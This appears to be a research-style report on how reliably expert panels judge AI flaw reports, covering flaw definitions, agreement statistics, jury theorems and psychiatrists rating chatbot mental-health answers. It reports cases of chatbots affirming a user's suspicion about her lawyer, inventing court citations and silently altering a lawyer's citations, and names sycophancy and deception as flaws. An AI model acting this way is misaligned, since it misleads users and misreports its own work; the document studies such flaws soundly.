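# How consistently expert panels judge whether an AI behaviour is a genuine flaw

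## What a panel decides, and how agreement is measured

In an AI flaw report, the submitter argues, with evidence, that an AI system behaves in a way it should not. Users, academics and security testers send these reports to the vendor (the organisation that develops or supplies the system), to public incident databases or to bodies that coordinate security fixes. Deciding whether a report shows a genuine flaw is called adjudication. It can fall to a vendor panel, made up of the vendor's own people or its partners, or to an independent panel, whose members neither the vendor nor the submitter employs or selects. Almost nobody has directly tested how often two competent panels would give the same verdict on the same report. The question needs careful definition, because "Is this a flaw?" combines several questions and the obvious measure of agreement, the percentage of matching verdicts, can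 be badly misleading.

### Four questions in one verdict

A researcher might file a flaw report about a chatbot that gives confident legal advice and backs it with court cases that do not exist. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a pending US federal suit over similar behaviour. The insurer Nippon Life alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim showed ChatGPT her correspondence with her lawyer and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. It alleges that after ChatGPT said he had, she dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write more than 60 court filings, which included a fabricated citation. A panel reviewing the researcher's report would have four separate things to decide.

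A panel has to decide whether the reported behaviour happened and whether it recurs. A transcript shows one run on one day, and vendors change their models often. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore ask reporters for timestamps, steps to reproduce the behaviour and, for bad outputs, their frequency across relevant prompts. A panel with access to the same version of the model can largely settle both questions by running it.

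It is harder to judge whether the behaviour breaches a standard, because somebody has to say what the standard is. Sometimes the vendor has written one down in the model card, its public document on what a model is for, what it can do and where it fails. Often the standard is only implied, and the vendor's own statements conflict. In its filings in the Nippon Life case, OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a helpful tool "that advances access to justice" and, a few paragraphs later, as a predictor of word sequences that cannot have the knowledge or intent Nippon attributes to it. Kalish accuses the company of wanting the benefit of both descriptions. The court has to rule on legal liability, not flaws, but a panel judging flaws would face the same difficulty. Members who hold the product to the first description will probably see an invented case as a breach, while those who start from the second may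 not.

Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw also depends on the task. A Connecticut lawyer told his state's supreme court that he had done his own research, and that the errors in his filing appeared when he pasted his drafts into ChatGPT to improve them. The court noted that ChatGPT had added some citations and altered others without his knowledge, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT вигадав судові рішення, а адвокат подав їх до суду* (2026). Chatbots are known to invent cases when asked research questions, but altering citations in a draft that needed only polishing breaches a much clearer expectation, regardless of what the vendor put in the card.

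*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) starts from the fact that machine-learning models make mistakes and that users know it. Its example is a spam filter. A report that the filter let one junk email through is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may change little, but a method for getting past the filter at will is useful to know. Some outputs, at the far end of the paper's spectrum, are so bad that even one is unacceptable. The panel must therefore work out whether the invented cases are isolated or systematic, and to do that it needs some idea of what error rate is tolerable.

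Finally, the panel decides whether the behaviour matters. A fake citation that the user spots at once wastes a minute. In the Connecticut case, the lawyer had to complete six hours of training, and he and his firm each had to donate $1,000. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted academic researchers for *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting form. The researchers wanted harm to individuals kept separate from harm to society, and a behaviour can rank high on one scale and low on the other.

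We should expect more agreement on some of these questions than on others. In an article on rater reliability in *Biochemia Medica*, McHugh contrasts recording whether a sepsis patient survived, where observers will seldom differ, with grading the redness around a wound, where reliable scores take training and testing. Judging whether the model produced a fake citation is close to recording survival, while judging whether the fake citation matters is more like grading redness. If panels report only "accepted" or "rejected", two panels can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts, with no record of where they disagreed.

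### What counts as a flaw

A definition can settle some of this in advance. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Intent means the stated purpose and performance targets, and scope means the boundaries of intended use, including known limitations. Adjudicators can then compare the behaviour with a document rather than rely on their own taste. One sample statement in the paper sets a numerical standard for a malware detector, with a tolerable false-positive rate of 0.001 and a tolerable false-negative rate of 0.1 for each large customer.

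Most cards are nothing like that, and because the definition depends on the card, the same output can be a flaw in one model and not in another. Cattell and colleagues consider the card for a Mistral base model too sparse for the process, in contrast to the long card for Meta's Llama 2. A vendor could also list invented citations as a known limitation, which would stop them from counting as flaws. Even a precise card leaves room for dispute. If a vendor promises that a hiring model is free of demographic bias and states no margin of error, any small deviation is strictly a violation, but Cattell and colleagues accept that a panel might decline to recognise one that is within industry norms. They also want common but unforeseen uses to count as in scope, which would probably include legal advice from a general chatbot. They propose numerical thresholds for "common" and an independent panel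 to hear disputes, similar to the appeals and mediation that already exist in software security, and they planned a pilot at the DEF CON hacker convention.

Longpre and colleagues use a broader definition in their 2025 paper on third-party disclosure and again in FLARE-AI. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. This includes expected behaviour and violations of unwritten policies. Invented court cases easily meet the definition. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), a plain account of the proposal, names hallucination (false information offered as fact) as a flaw without any condition about error rates.

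The breadth suits FLARE-AI's purpose of not turning away good reports at intake, but it gives adjudicators much less help in deciding which reports to reject. An implicit policy might be the vendor's, a profession's or the general public's, and the paper acknowledges that defining a reportable flaw involves value judgements that others may dispute. The 12 existing reporting systems it surveys already differ in what they accept. Some take only vulnerabilities, others take only incidents that have already happened, and Google's AI programme recognises four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of three.

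Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Under the August 2026 version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a security vulnerability must be reproducible, clearly defined, widely agreed to be undesirable, capable of causing concrete near-term harm in malicious hands, and fixable. Most other problems are behavioural flaws, including sycophancy, manipulation and deception, and to these Transluce applies "more subjective judgment on a case-by-case basis". Fake legal citations would belong in this second category. The policy governs when Transluce warns a developer or publishes, not whether a flaw is real, so it is only indirect evidence of how flaws are judged. Still, because a vulnerability must be widely agreed to be undesirable, contested cases end up in the second category.

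| Definition | Did it happen and recur? | Does it breach a standard? | Systematic or expected error? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell and colleagues | Samples and reruns | Model card; judgement where the card is vague or silent | Judgement, unless the card states a rate | Judgement |
| Longpre and colleagues | Evidence in the report | Judgement wherever the policy is implicit | Judgement, with frequency figures to help | Judgement |
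| Transluce, security vulnerability | Must be reproducible | Must be widely agreed to be undesirable | No explicit test | Must threaten concrete, near-term harm |
| Transluce, behavioural flaw | No explicit test | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement |

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers measure how much judgements vary by giving the same items to two or more judges and comparing the answers. Simply counting matches can be misleading, because some answers match by chance. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of statistics notes, gives an example in which one observer says yes to 20 cases in 100 and no to the rest, while a second says no to all of them. They agree on 80% of cases, although the second observer has not distinguished between cases at all. The notes also mention a real panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate, with pairs of members agreeing between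 60% and 82.5% of the time. If the members tended to call 80% of operations appropriate, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, so the published range by itself does not show how much better than chance they did.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ for the proportion that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

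$p_e$ is the product of the two judges' rates of saying "flaw" plus the product of their rates of saying "no flaw". The top of the fraction is their agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two judges rule on two batches of 100 flaw reports each.

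| | Both say flaw | Both say no | Only judge A says flaw | Only judge B says flaw | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws common | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Flaws rare | 2 | 84 | 7 | 7 | 86% | 84% | 0.15 |

In the batch where flaws are common, each judge accepts 30 reports and rejects 70. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. In the batch where flaws are rare, each judge accepts 9 and rejects 91. Chance agreement is 0.836, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.15. Raw agreement is higher in the second batch (0.86 compared with 0.80), but kappa is more than two thirds lower.

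The reason is that two judges who knew only that most reports fail would both guess rejection and so agree most of the time. Nearly all of the 86% consists of joint rejections. Agreement is lower on the reports that judge A accepts. Judge B also accepts 20 of those 30 reports in the common-flaw batch, but only 2 of 9 in the rare-flaw batch. The rare-flaw figure is the one that matters to someone submitting a genuine flaw.

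Some of the drop, though, can come from the batch alone and not from the judges. *Measurement in Health and Disease* derives kappa for two judges who are each correct with probability $q$, whatever the true answer (a strong assumption, as the notes admit), when a share $\pi$ of the items are truly positive:

$$\kappa = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{(1-2q)^2} + \pi(1-\pi)}$$

Two judges who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree on 82% of reports in any batch, but their kappa will be 0.64 if half the reports show genuine flaws, 0.39 if one in ten does, and 0.12 if one in fifty does. Comparing kappas from two panels therefore requires knowing what share of reports each panel accepted. A study that deliberately includes many clear flaws will also produce a higher kappa than the same judges would reach on the reports a vendor ordinarily receives.

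The usual verbal labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*: slight up to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, substantial to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for a single worked example. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out a stricter scale proposed by McHugh, in which 0.40 to 0.59 is weak and only 0.80 and above is strong. The 0.52 above is therefore "moderate" or "weak" depending on the scale. As that paper relays it, part of McHugh's case is that 0.61 cannot be "substantial" in a clinical laboratory, where it would mean about 40% errors. This mistakes kappa for a percentage (0.52 went with 80% raw agreement here), but the underlying point is fair, since how much agreement is enough depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would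 do.

### More judges, and scores instead of verdicts

Panels usually have more than two members, some members miss some cases, and many panels score severity on a scale. Krippendorff's alpha handles all of this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance would produce. For two judges and a yes/no verdict it lands close to kappa: the two batches above give 0.53 and 0.15. On an ordered scale, alpha counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. In one of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers and 12 items, alpha is 0.74 if the five possible values are unrelated categories and 0.82 if they are ranks, with no change in anyone's answers. The customary bar is 0.800, with 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions,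 in Krippendorff's own words as quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*. These are conventions too.

For numerical scores, many researchers prefer the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from the judges. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give the example of six spinal measurements with a true variance of 9.6 and an error variance of 12.8, which makes the reliability 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. They suggest treating values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent, though they stress that no standard values exist. Like kappa, the ICC drops when the items are very similar, even if the judges are careful.

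An ICC also comes in several forms, and two of the differences between them matter a good deal for flaw panels. First, an ICC can describe either a single judge or the mean of several. The mean is generally more reliable, so agreement among the members of one panel differs from agreement between two panels. Second, some forms count a constant gap between judges as disagreement and others don't. Suppose judge A scores five reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for severity, and judge B scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The "consistency" form of the ICC is a perfect 1, because B always scores two points higher than A. The "absolute agreement" form is 0.56. The absolute form is the one that matters for verdicts, because if the panel accepts anything scoring 5 or more, A accepts one report and B accepts three.

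### Noise, bias and being right

Judge B's extra two points are an example of bias, a lean of verdicts in one direction. Noise is unwanted, directionless scatter among verdicts on the same case. Kappa barely distinguishes bias from noise. If all 20 disagreements in the batch where flaws are common ran the same way, an independent judge might accept 40 reports and a vendor's judge only 20 of those. Raw agreement would still be 80%, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.55.

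A panel member's lean toward accepting or rejecting shows only in the acceptance rates, so Landis and Koch test for it separately. In their data, two neurologists classified the same 149 Winnipeg patients for multiple sclerosis and chose the same category for 64 of them (43%). The Winnipeg neurologist put 84 patients in the "certain" category and the New Orleans neurologist put 44 there, which means much of their disagreement ran in one direction. We can't tell from the counts which neurologist was more accurate.

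A bias that both judges share is worse, because then even their acceptance rates match. If two judges from the same company both regard invented citations as normal chatbot behaviour, they will both reject every report of them. Adding more judges reduces noise, but it will not correct the bias if the new judges think the same way. Detecting the bias requires judges from elsewhere or cases with a known answer.

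Agreement among judges does not show that their verdicts are correct. *Concordance Analysis* (2011), a tutorial in *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, covers how closely raters agree, not whether they are right. When two judges disagree on a yes/no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so 20 disagreements in 100 reports mean that at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. Any or all of the matching verdicts could also be wrong, since both judges may have made the same mistake.

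How far a panel's answer can be called correct depends on which of the four questions it addresses. Rerunning the model will show whether it invents cases, and a large enough sample will show how often. Reruns can't settle whether one invented case in fifty answers is too many, or whether a warning in the model card excuses it. Somebody with the authority to set the standard has to decide that, and until they do, agreement between independent panels is about the most that anyone can measure.

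## What theory predicts about panels of fallible judges

Suppose for now that every flaw report has a right answer for the panel to find. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out how well a majority vote should do at this. His theorem assumes that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong (in the basic version, all judges are equally good). It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistake on a report doesn't make another judge more or less likely to get it wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more accurate as an odd-sized panel grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

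If each judge is right with probability $p$, a majority of $n$ judges is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each judge is right 70% of the time, all members of a three-judge panel are right in 34% of cases and exactly two are right in 44%, so the majority is right in 78%. With five judges, the majority is right in 84%.

Two panels agree with each other less often than each is right. Two five-member panels disagree whenever one is right and the other wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27%, of cases. Each panel would need fifteen members to bring that below 10%. These figures depend heavily on how accurate the judges are, and the 70% is only an illustration. If each judge were right 90% of the time, two five-member panels would disagree on fewer than 2% of reports.

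### When few reports are genuine

The five-member panel errs on 16% of genuine reports and 16% of the others, but far more than 16% of its acceptances can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports show genuine flaws. The panel accepts about 84 of these and about 147 of the other 900, so only 36% of the reports it accepts are genuine. About 98% of its rejections are correct. A second panel of the same quality would accept only 41% of the reports that the first one accepted. The panel makes 163 mistakes in total, whereas rejecting every report would produce 100.

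A stricter voting rule helps, at a price. If acceptance takes four votes out of five, the panel accepts 53 genuine reports and 28 others. About 66% of its acceptances are then genuine, but it turns away nearly half of the genuine flaws. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that the best rule depends on the base rate and on the cost of each kind of mistake, which they combine in one ratio:

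$$R = \frac{\text{share not genuine} \times \text{cost of a wrong acceptance}}{\text{share genuine} \times \text{cost of a wrong rejection}}$$

The higher the ratio, the more votes a panel should require to accept a flaw as genuine. In this example $R$ is 9 if both mistakes are equally bad, and the best rule is to require four votes out of five. A simple majority becomes the best rule only once missing a genuine flaw is about four times as bad as accepting a false one. A vendor that pays for every fix and a user exposed to the harm will probably weigh the two mistakes differently, so two equally skilled panels could choose different rules in good faith and end up with very different acceptance rates.

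### Averaging scores

Some panels score severity and average the scores. Averaging leaves the real differences between reports intact and divides the variance from the judges' scatter by the number of judges. If one judge's scores have an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ judges has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. It also gives the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of size $k$ drawn from the same pool.

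A single-judge ICC of 0.27 is towards the top of the range that Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, found among psychiatrists rating AI answers. Starting from that value, three judges raise the ICC to 0.53 and five to 0.65, and it takes about eleven to reach 0.80. If the scores follow a bell curve and each panel accepts the half of the reports it scores as most serious, two three-member panels will give the same verdict on 68% of reports, compared with 50% by chance. Two eleven-member panels will agree on about 80%, so they will still reach opposite verdicts on about one report in five.

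A single expert's judgement can be much less reliable. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, analysed an experiment in which 412 scientists re-reviewed 48 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. They estimated that three reviewers yield a reliability of 0.2 for a proposal's overall impact, and that 12 are needed to reach 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this implies a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

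### Errors that judges share

These calculations assume that the judges' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee this, because judges who never influence one another may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. Members of a flaw panel read the same transcript and model card, and they may share professional assumptions about how chatbots normally behave.

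For example, suppose one report in six is misleading to every judge, perhaps because a serious fault looks like an ordinary hallucination. If each judge is right on only 20% of those reports and on 80% of the rest, each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 70% | 70% |
| Five-member majority is right | 84% | 79% |
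| Two five-member panels disagree | 27% | 11% |
| Both panels are wrong | 3% | 15% |

The judges with the blind spot would seem more reliable to anyone comparing the two panels' verdicts, but their panels are less accurate. Even an unlimited panel of them would get every misleading report wrong and every other report right, for an accuracy of 83%, slightly below that of five independent judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more general version of the theorem, in which a very large panel does only as well as its evidence allows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) contains a simulation with the same pattern, using 14 judges who are each right 70% of the time. When the judges' errors were strongly correlated rather than independent, the panel split (with at least two judges on each side) in 63% of cases instead of 95%, and unanimous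 wrong verdicts rose from about 5 in 100 million to about 1.5 in 100.

The effect on agreement reverses if each panel has its own blind spot. If vendor staff misread one sixth of the reports and outside academics misread a different sixth, chosen independently, five-member panels from the two groups will disagree on about 33% of reports, more than if every judge erred separately. A matching verdict from panels with different backgrounds is therefore better evidence than one from two panels at the same company.

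Researchers have measured shared errors most directly in panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers classify how pairs of sentences relate logically. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is $r$, a panel of $n$ judges is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, where independence would have predicted about 0.02%. However many judges join, the number of effective votes cannot exceed $1/r$. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a correlation of 0.1, at which a thousand voters are worth about ten.

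Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. That doesn't explain most of the overlap, since the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Li and Hai used tasks with known answers, such as whether a computer program is correct, and also found strongly correlated errors. They derive the error rate that remains in an unlimited panel:

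$$\varepsilon_\infty = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{r_L}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $r_L$ is the correlation between the judges' underlying leanings before voting. If $r_L$ is 0.6, close to the average that Li and Hai measured between open models of different families, an unlimited number of judges who are each right 70% of the time would only cut the error rate from 30% to 25%.

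Human panels probably do better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly assuming that annotators are interchangeable. But the judgements of specialists who trained together could overlap more than those of a large pool of annotators. People also share shortcuts. The grant reviewers were most consistent when rating the applicant, and Forscher and colleagues suspect that they may have been counting publications and past grants. Different reviewers will get similar counts whether or not those counts are a good measure of merit. Members of a flaw panel could likewise agree because they all relied on the submitter's reputation.

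Shared errors can also favour one verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a highly specific claim is hard to recognise when it is true and easy to dismiss when it is false. Many flaw reports are this specific, such as a report that a model alters citations only when it edits a lawyer's draft. Judges could then be right less than half the time on genuine reports and still have a good overall record. On those reports Condorcet's result reverses, and a larger panel is more likely than a smaller one to reject a real flaw.

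### Reports near the line

The overall rate of disagreement does not show how widely the rate varies between reports. If each judge has a 90% chance of accepting a particular report, two five-member panels will disagree about it less than 2% of the time. If the chance is 55%, they will disagree 48% of the time. At exactly 50%, using larger panels does not reduce disagreement.

This is why agreement statistics fall when the items are very similar. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, responded to a study that had found zero agreement among reviewers of top-quality grant proposals. Using real reviews of proposals across the whole range of quality, they showed that estimates of agreement will often be zero when they cover only proposals of similar merit. A vendor that discards hopeless reports and fixes obvious faults would send its panel only the middle of the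 range, and low agreement there would be weak evidence about the judges' competence.

When judges split over the severity of a truly borderline case, the disagreement may not matter much, since neither verdict is far wrong. This reasoning does not apply to factual questions, such as whether a behaviour recurs, where rerunning the model would help more than adding judges.

### Voting on the questions or on the verdict

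Two panels with identical opinions can return opposite verdicts if they count votes differently. Suppose a genuine flaw requires a yes to all four questions that make up the verdict. On a five-member panel, one member thinks there was no breach, another thinks the behaviour is an expected error, and a third thinks it doesn't matter. Every other answer is yes. Each question passes by at least four votes to one, so a panel that votes question by question accepts the report. If the members vote only on the final verdict, three of the five reject it.

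The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, and notes that the better choice depends on what the members are good at judging. For flaw reports, the difference could be large. If each member is right 90% of the time on each question, with all errors independent, a panel that votes question by question will accept 97% of genuine flaws. A panel that votes on the verdict will accept only 77%, because a member who gets any one question wrong votes to reject. Voting on the verdict wrongly accepts fewer reports that fail on exactly one question (0.3% instead of 0.8%), but that gain is small compared with the increase in missed flaws.

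### When there may be no right answer

When nobody can look up the right answer, one of the two main schools of thought treats it as real but hidden. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records without knowing the patients' true responses. Applied to flaw reports, the method might start from the majority verdicts and estimate how often each judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a report. It then recalculates the probability that each report describes a genuine flaw, giving more weight to judges who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

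A panel that takes this view treats disagreement as error. It answers "yes" when the behaviour is likely enough to be a genuine flaw, given how bad each kind of mistake would be. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time and a 10% base rate, a vote of three to two in favour means a 21% chance that the behaviour is a genuine flaw. The chance is 59% after a vote of four to one, and 88% after a unanimous vote.

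*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the method's key assumption, that judges answer independently once the truth is fixed. If four of five judges make the same mistakes, that assumption fails, and the method may well rate the fifth as less reliable even though that judge was right. In Kohli's main test, the method scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote. It also sorts items into distinct classes, but the severity of a flaw is probably a matter of degree. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality is continuous, the method settles on whichever set of classes fits the ratings best, and more data will not correct the mismatch.

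The opposing school is perspectivism. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue that judges can differ without anyone being wrong, because a case is ambiguous or several labels fit it. A majority vote then presents the majority's opinion as fact and discards information useful for borderline cases. They distinguish weak perspectivism, which gathers many views and then reduces them to one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps every label.

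A panel that must answer yes or no can adopt the weak version fairly easily. One form that Basile and colleagues describe uses at least 12 raters, keeps the majority label only if the majority is statistically significant, and discards the item otherwise. With 12 raters, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level requires at least ten votes for the same label. A five-member panel could not reach significance even if it were unanimous. A flaw panel can't discard a report, though, so it needs a default for contested ones. If the default is rejection, every ambiguous report fails, so this procedural rule is also a substantial policy choice.

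Strong perspectivism offers no single verdict. A panel could still return a yes or no so that the vendor knows whether to act, and publish the split and each side's reasons alongside it, but choosing the members would then be part of deciding the case. Jafari and colleagues take a similar view of their psychiatrists, whose disagreements they trace to coherent clinical philosophies. They argue that neither averaging nor a larger pool of raters can resolve such differences. That seems right if the aim is to settle which philosophy is correct, but less so if the aim is consistency. More judges drawn from the same mix of philosophies will make the average easier to reproduce, though a panel drawn from a different mix may still reach a different one.

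Basile and colleagues accept that some divergent labels come from inattention or error, and they list separating those from real differences of view as an open problem for perspectivism. Until someone solves it, a careless vote counts as much as a principled one.

Each of the two schools can fit different reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a jury theorem requires only that some fact makes an answer correct before the group votes, and that a social convention can supply this fact. A vendor's published error tolerance would probably be enough. Without a standard, a three-to-two vote shows how opinion divides among those five people, and five others could reasonably vote the other way.

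## How far specialists agree that an AI answer is harmful

When several raters assess the same AI answers for harm, their agreement ranges from below chance to nearly perfect. It seems to depend more on what researchers ask them to judge than on the raters' credentials.

Early studies found low agreement. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues asked the writer of each attack on a chatbot and three reviewers to rate how far the attack had succeeded. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32, which they called "poor to fair". Jafari and colleagues note that in the 2023 DICES dataset of safety ratings, demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement among raters. Most research of this kind used crowdworkers, which left open whether experts would agree more.

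### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate the same AI answers to mental health prompts. The researchers wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 answers. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then independently scored all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each answer.

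| Factor | ICC for one rater | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
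| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every one of these ICCs and alphas is poor by the usual conventions, and so is the ICC for all factors pooled, 0.269.

Raters disagreed most where mistakes would be most dangerous. On average, ratings differed from the three raters' mean by 0.60 points when the risk was reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 points for self-harm and 0.46 points for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

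Much of the disagreement followed a pattern. On the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly an answer states the AI's limits and recommends professional help, rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%). C also gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that rater A gave a 4. C said in an interview that a high grade required the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

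The interviews also showed a wider difference in outlook. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and tended to pass answers that couldn't. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never try again. C thought an answer that suited one cultural community could be completely wrong for another.

Jafari and colleagues describe C as strict throughout, seeing the answers as both less helpful and more dangerous than the others did, but the claim about danger contradicts their printed scale. A 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 are the mildest harm ratings of the three. If C used the scale as printed, C was the most lenient member of the panel about harm and B was the strictest. Knowing that a judge is demanding on one question may therefore be of little help in predicting how demanding they will be on another.

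The harm scores also sit close to the top of the scale, which means the psychiatrists saw few clearly dangerous answers. This lack of variety probably explains part of the low agreement on harm. The raters did not separate severity from likelihood much. Their scores for the two correlated at 0.91, although a severe harm can be unlikely.

### Whether the psychiatrists could have settled it

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration or adjudication would have helped. The raters had already had a calibration session, and a longer one might have produced conformity rather than independent judgement. The interviews suggested that the raters disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies, which they would have to abandon to agree. Rater B also said, "There's no blood test for a good response," whereas adjudication is based on the assumption that there is a correct answer to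 find.

Alpha can be negative just because some raters consistently score higher than others. The boundaries ratings, which are the main evidence, therefore support a weaker conclusion than Jafari and colleagues draw. They read the negative alpha as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But if each of three raters gave all the answers the same score, and that score differed from the other two raters' scores, alpha would be about −0.5 even though nobody had ranked any answer above another. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, which also fits a consistent difference between raters better than opposed rankings.

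A fixed gap is one of the easiest disagreements to remove, because someone can decide whether the answer has to say that it comes from an AI. The rubric already partly covered this. A score of 4 required a "clear role statement", which is close to C's reading. A score of 2 combined the lack of a disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis, so an answer with only the first fault did not properly fit. The researchers could have ruled either way, and A could have applied the ruling without giving up their clinical philosophy.

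Such a ruling would not have removed every source of disagreement. B pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." But we can't tell from this design how much of the disagreement is principled. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves. They explained their reasoning only after they had finished, when people naturally give a tidy account. We also can't tell how common each outlook is from three US-trained psychiatrists rating single replies to invented prompts. Jafari and colleagues accept much of this. They call the result an existence proof, ask for replication and acknowledge that further calibration might have helped.

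Agreement may also be unusually hard to reach in psychiatry. In trials of the DSM-5, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, kappa between clinicians who had met the patients ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

The best evidence that specialists can agree comes from the same field. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six licensed clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at varying risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions of safety, and alpha was 0.77. Their form had 30 items about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety. The form also resolved the point that divided A and C by classing a chatbot's failure to disclose explicitly that it is an AI as "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm.

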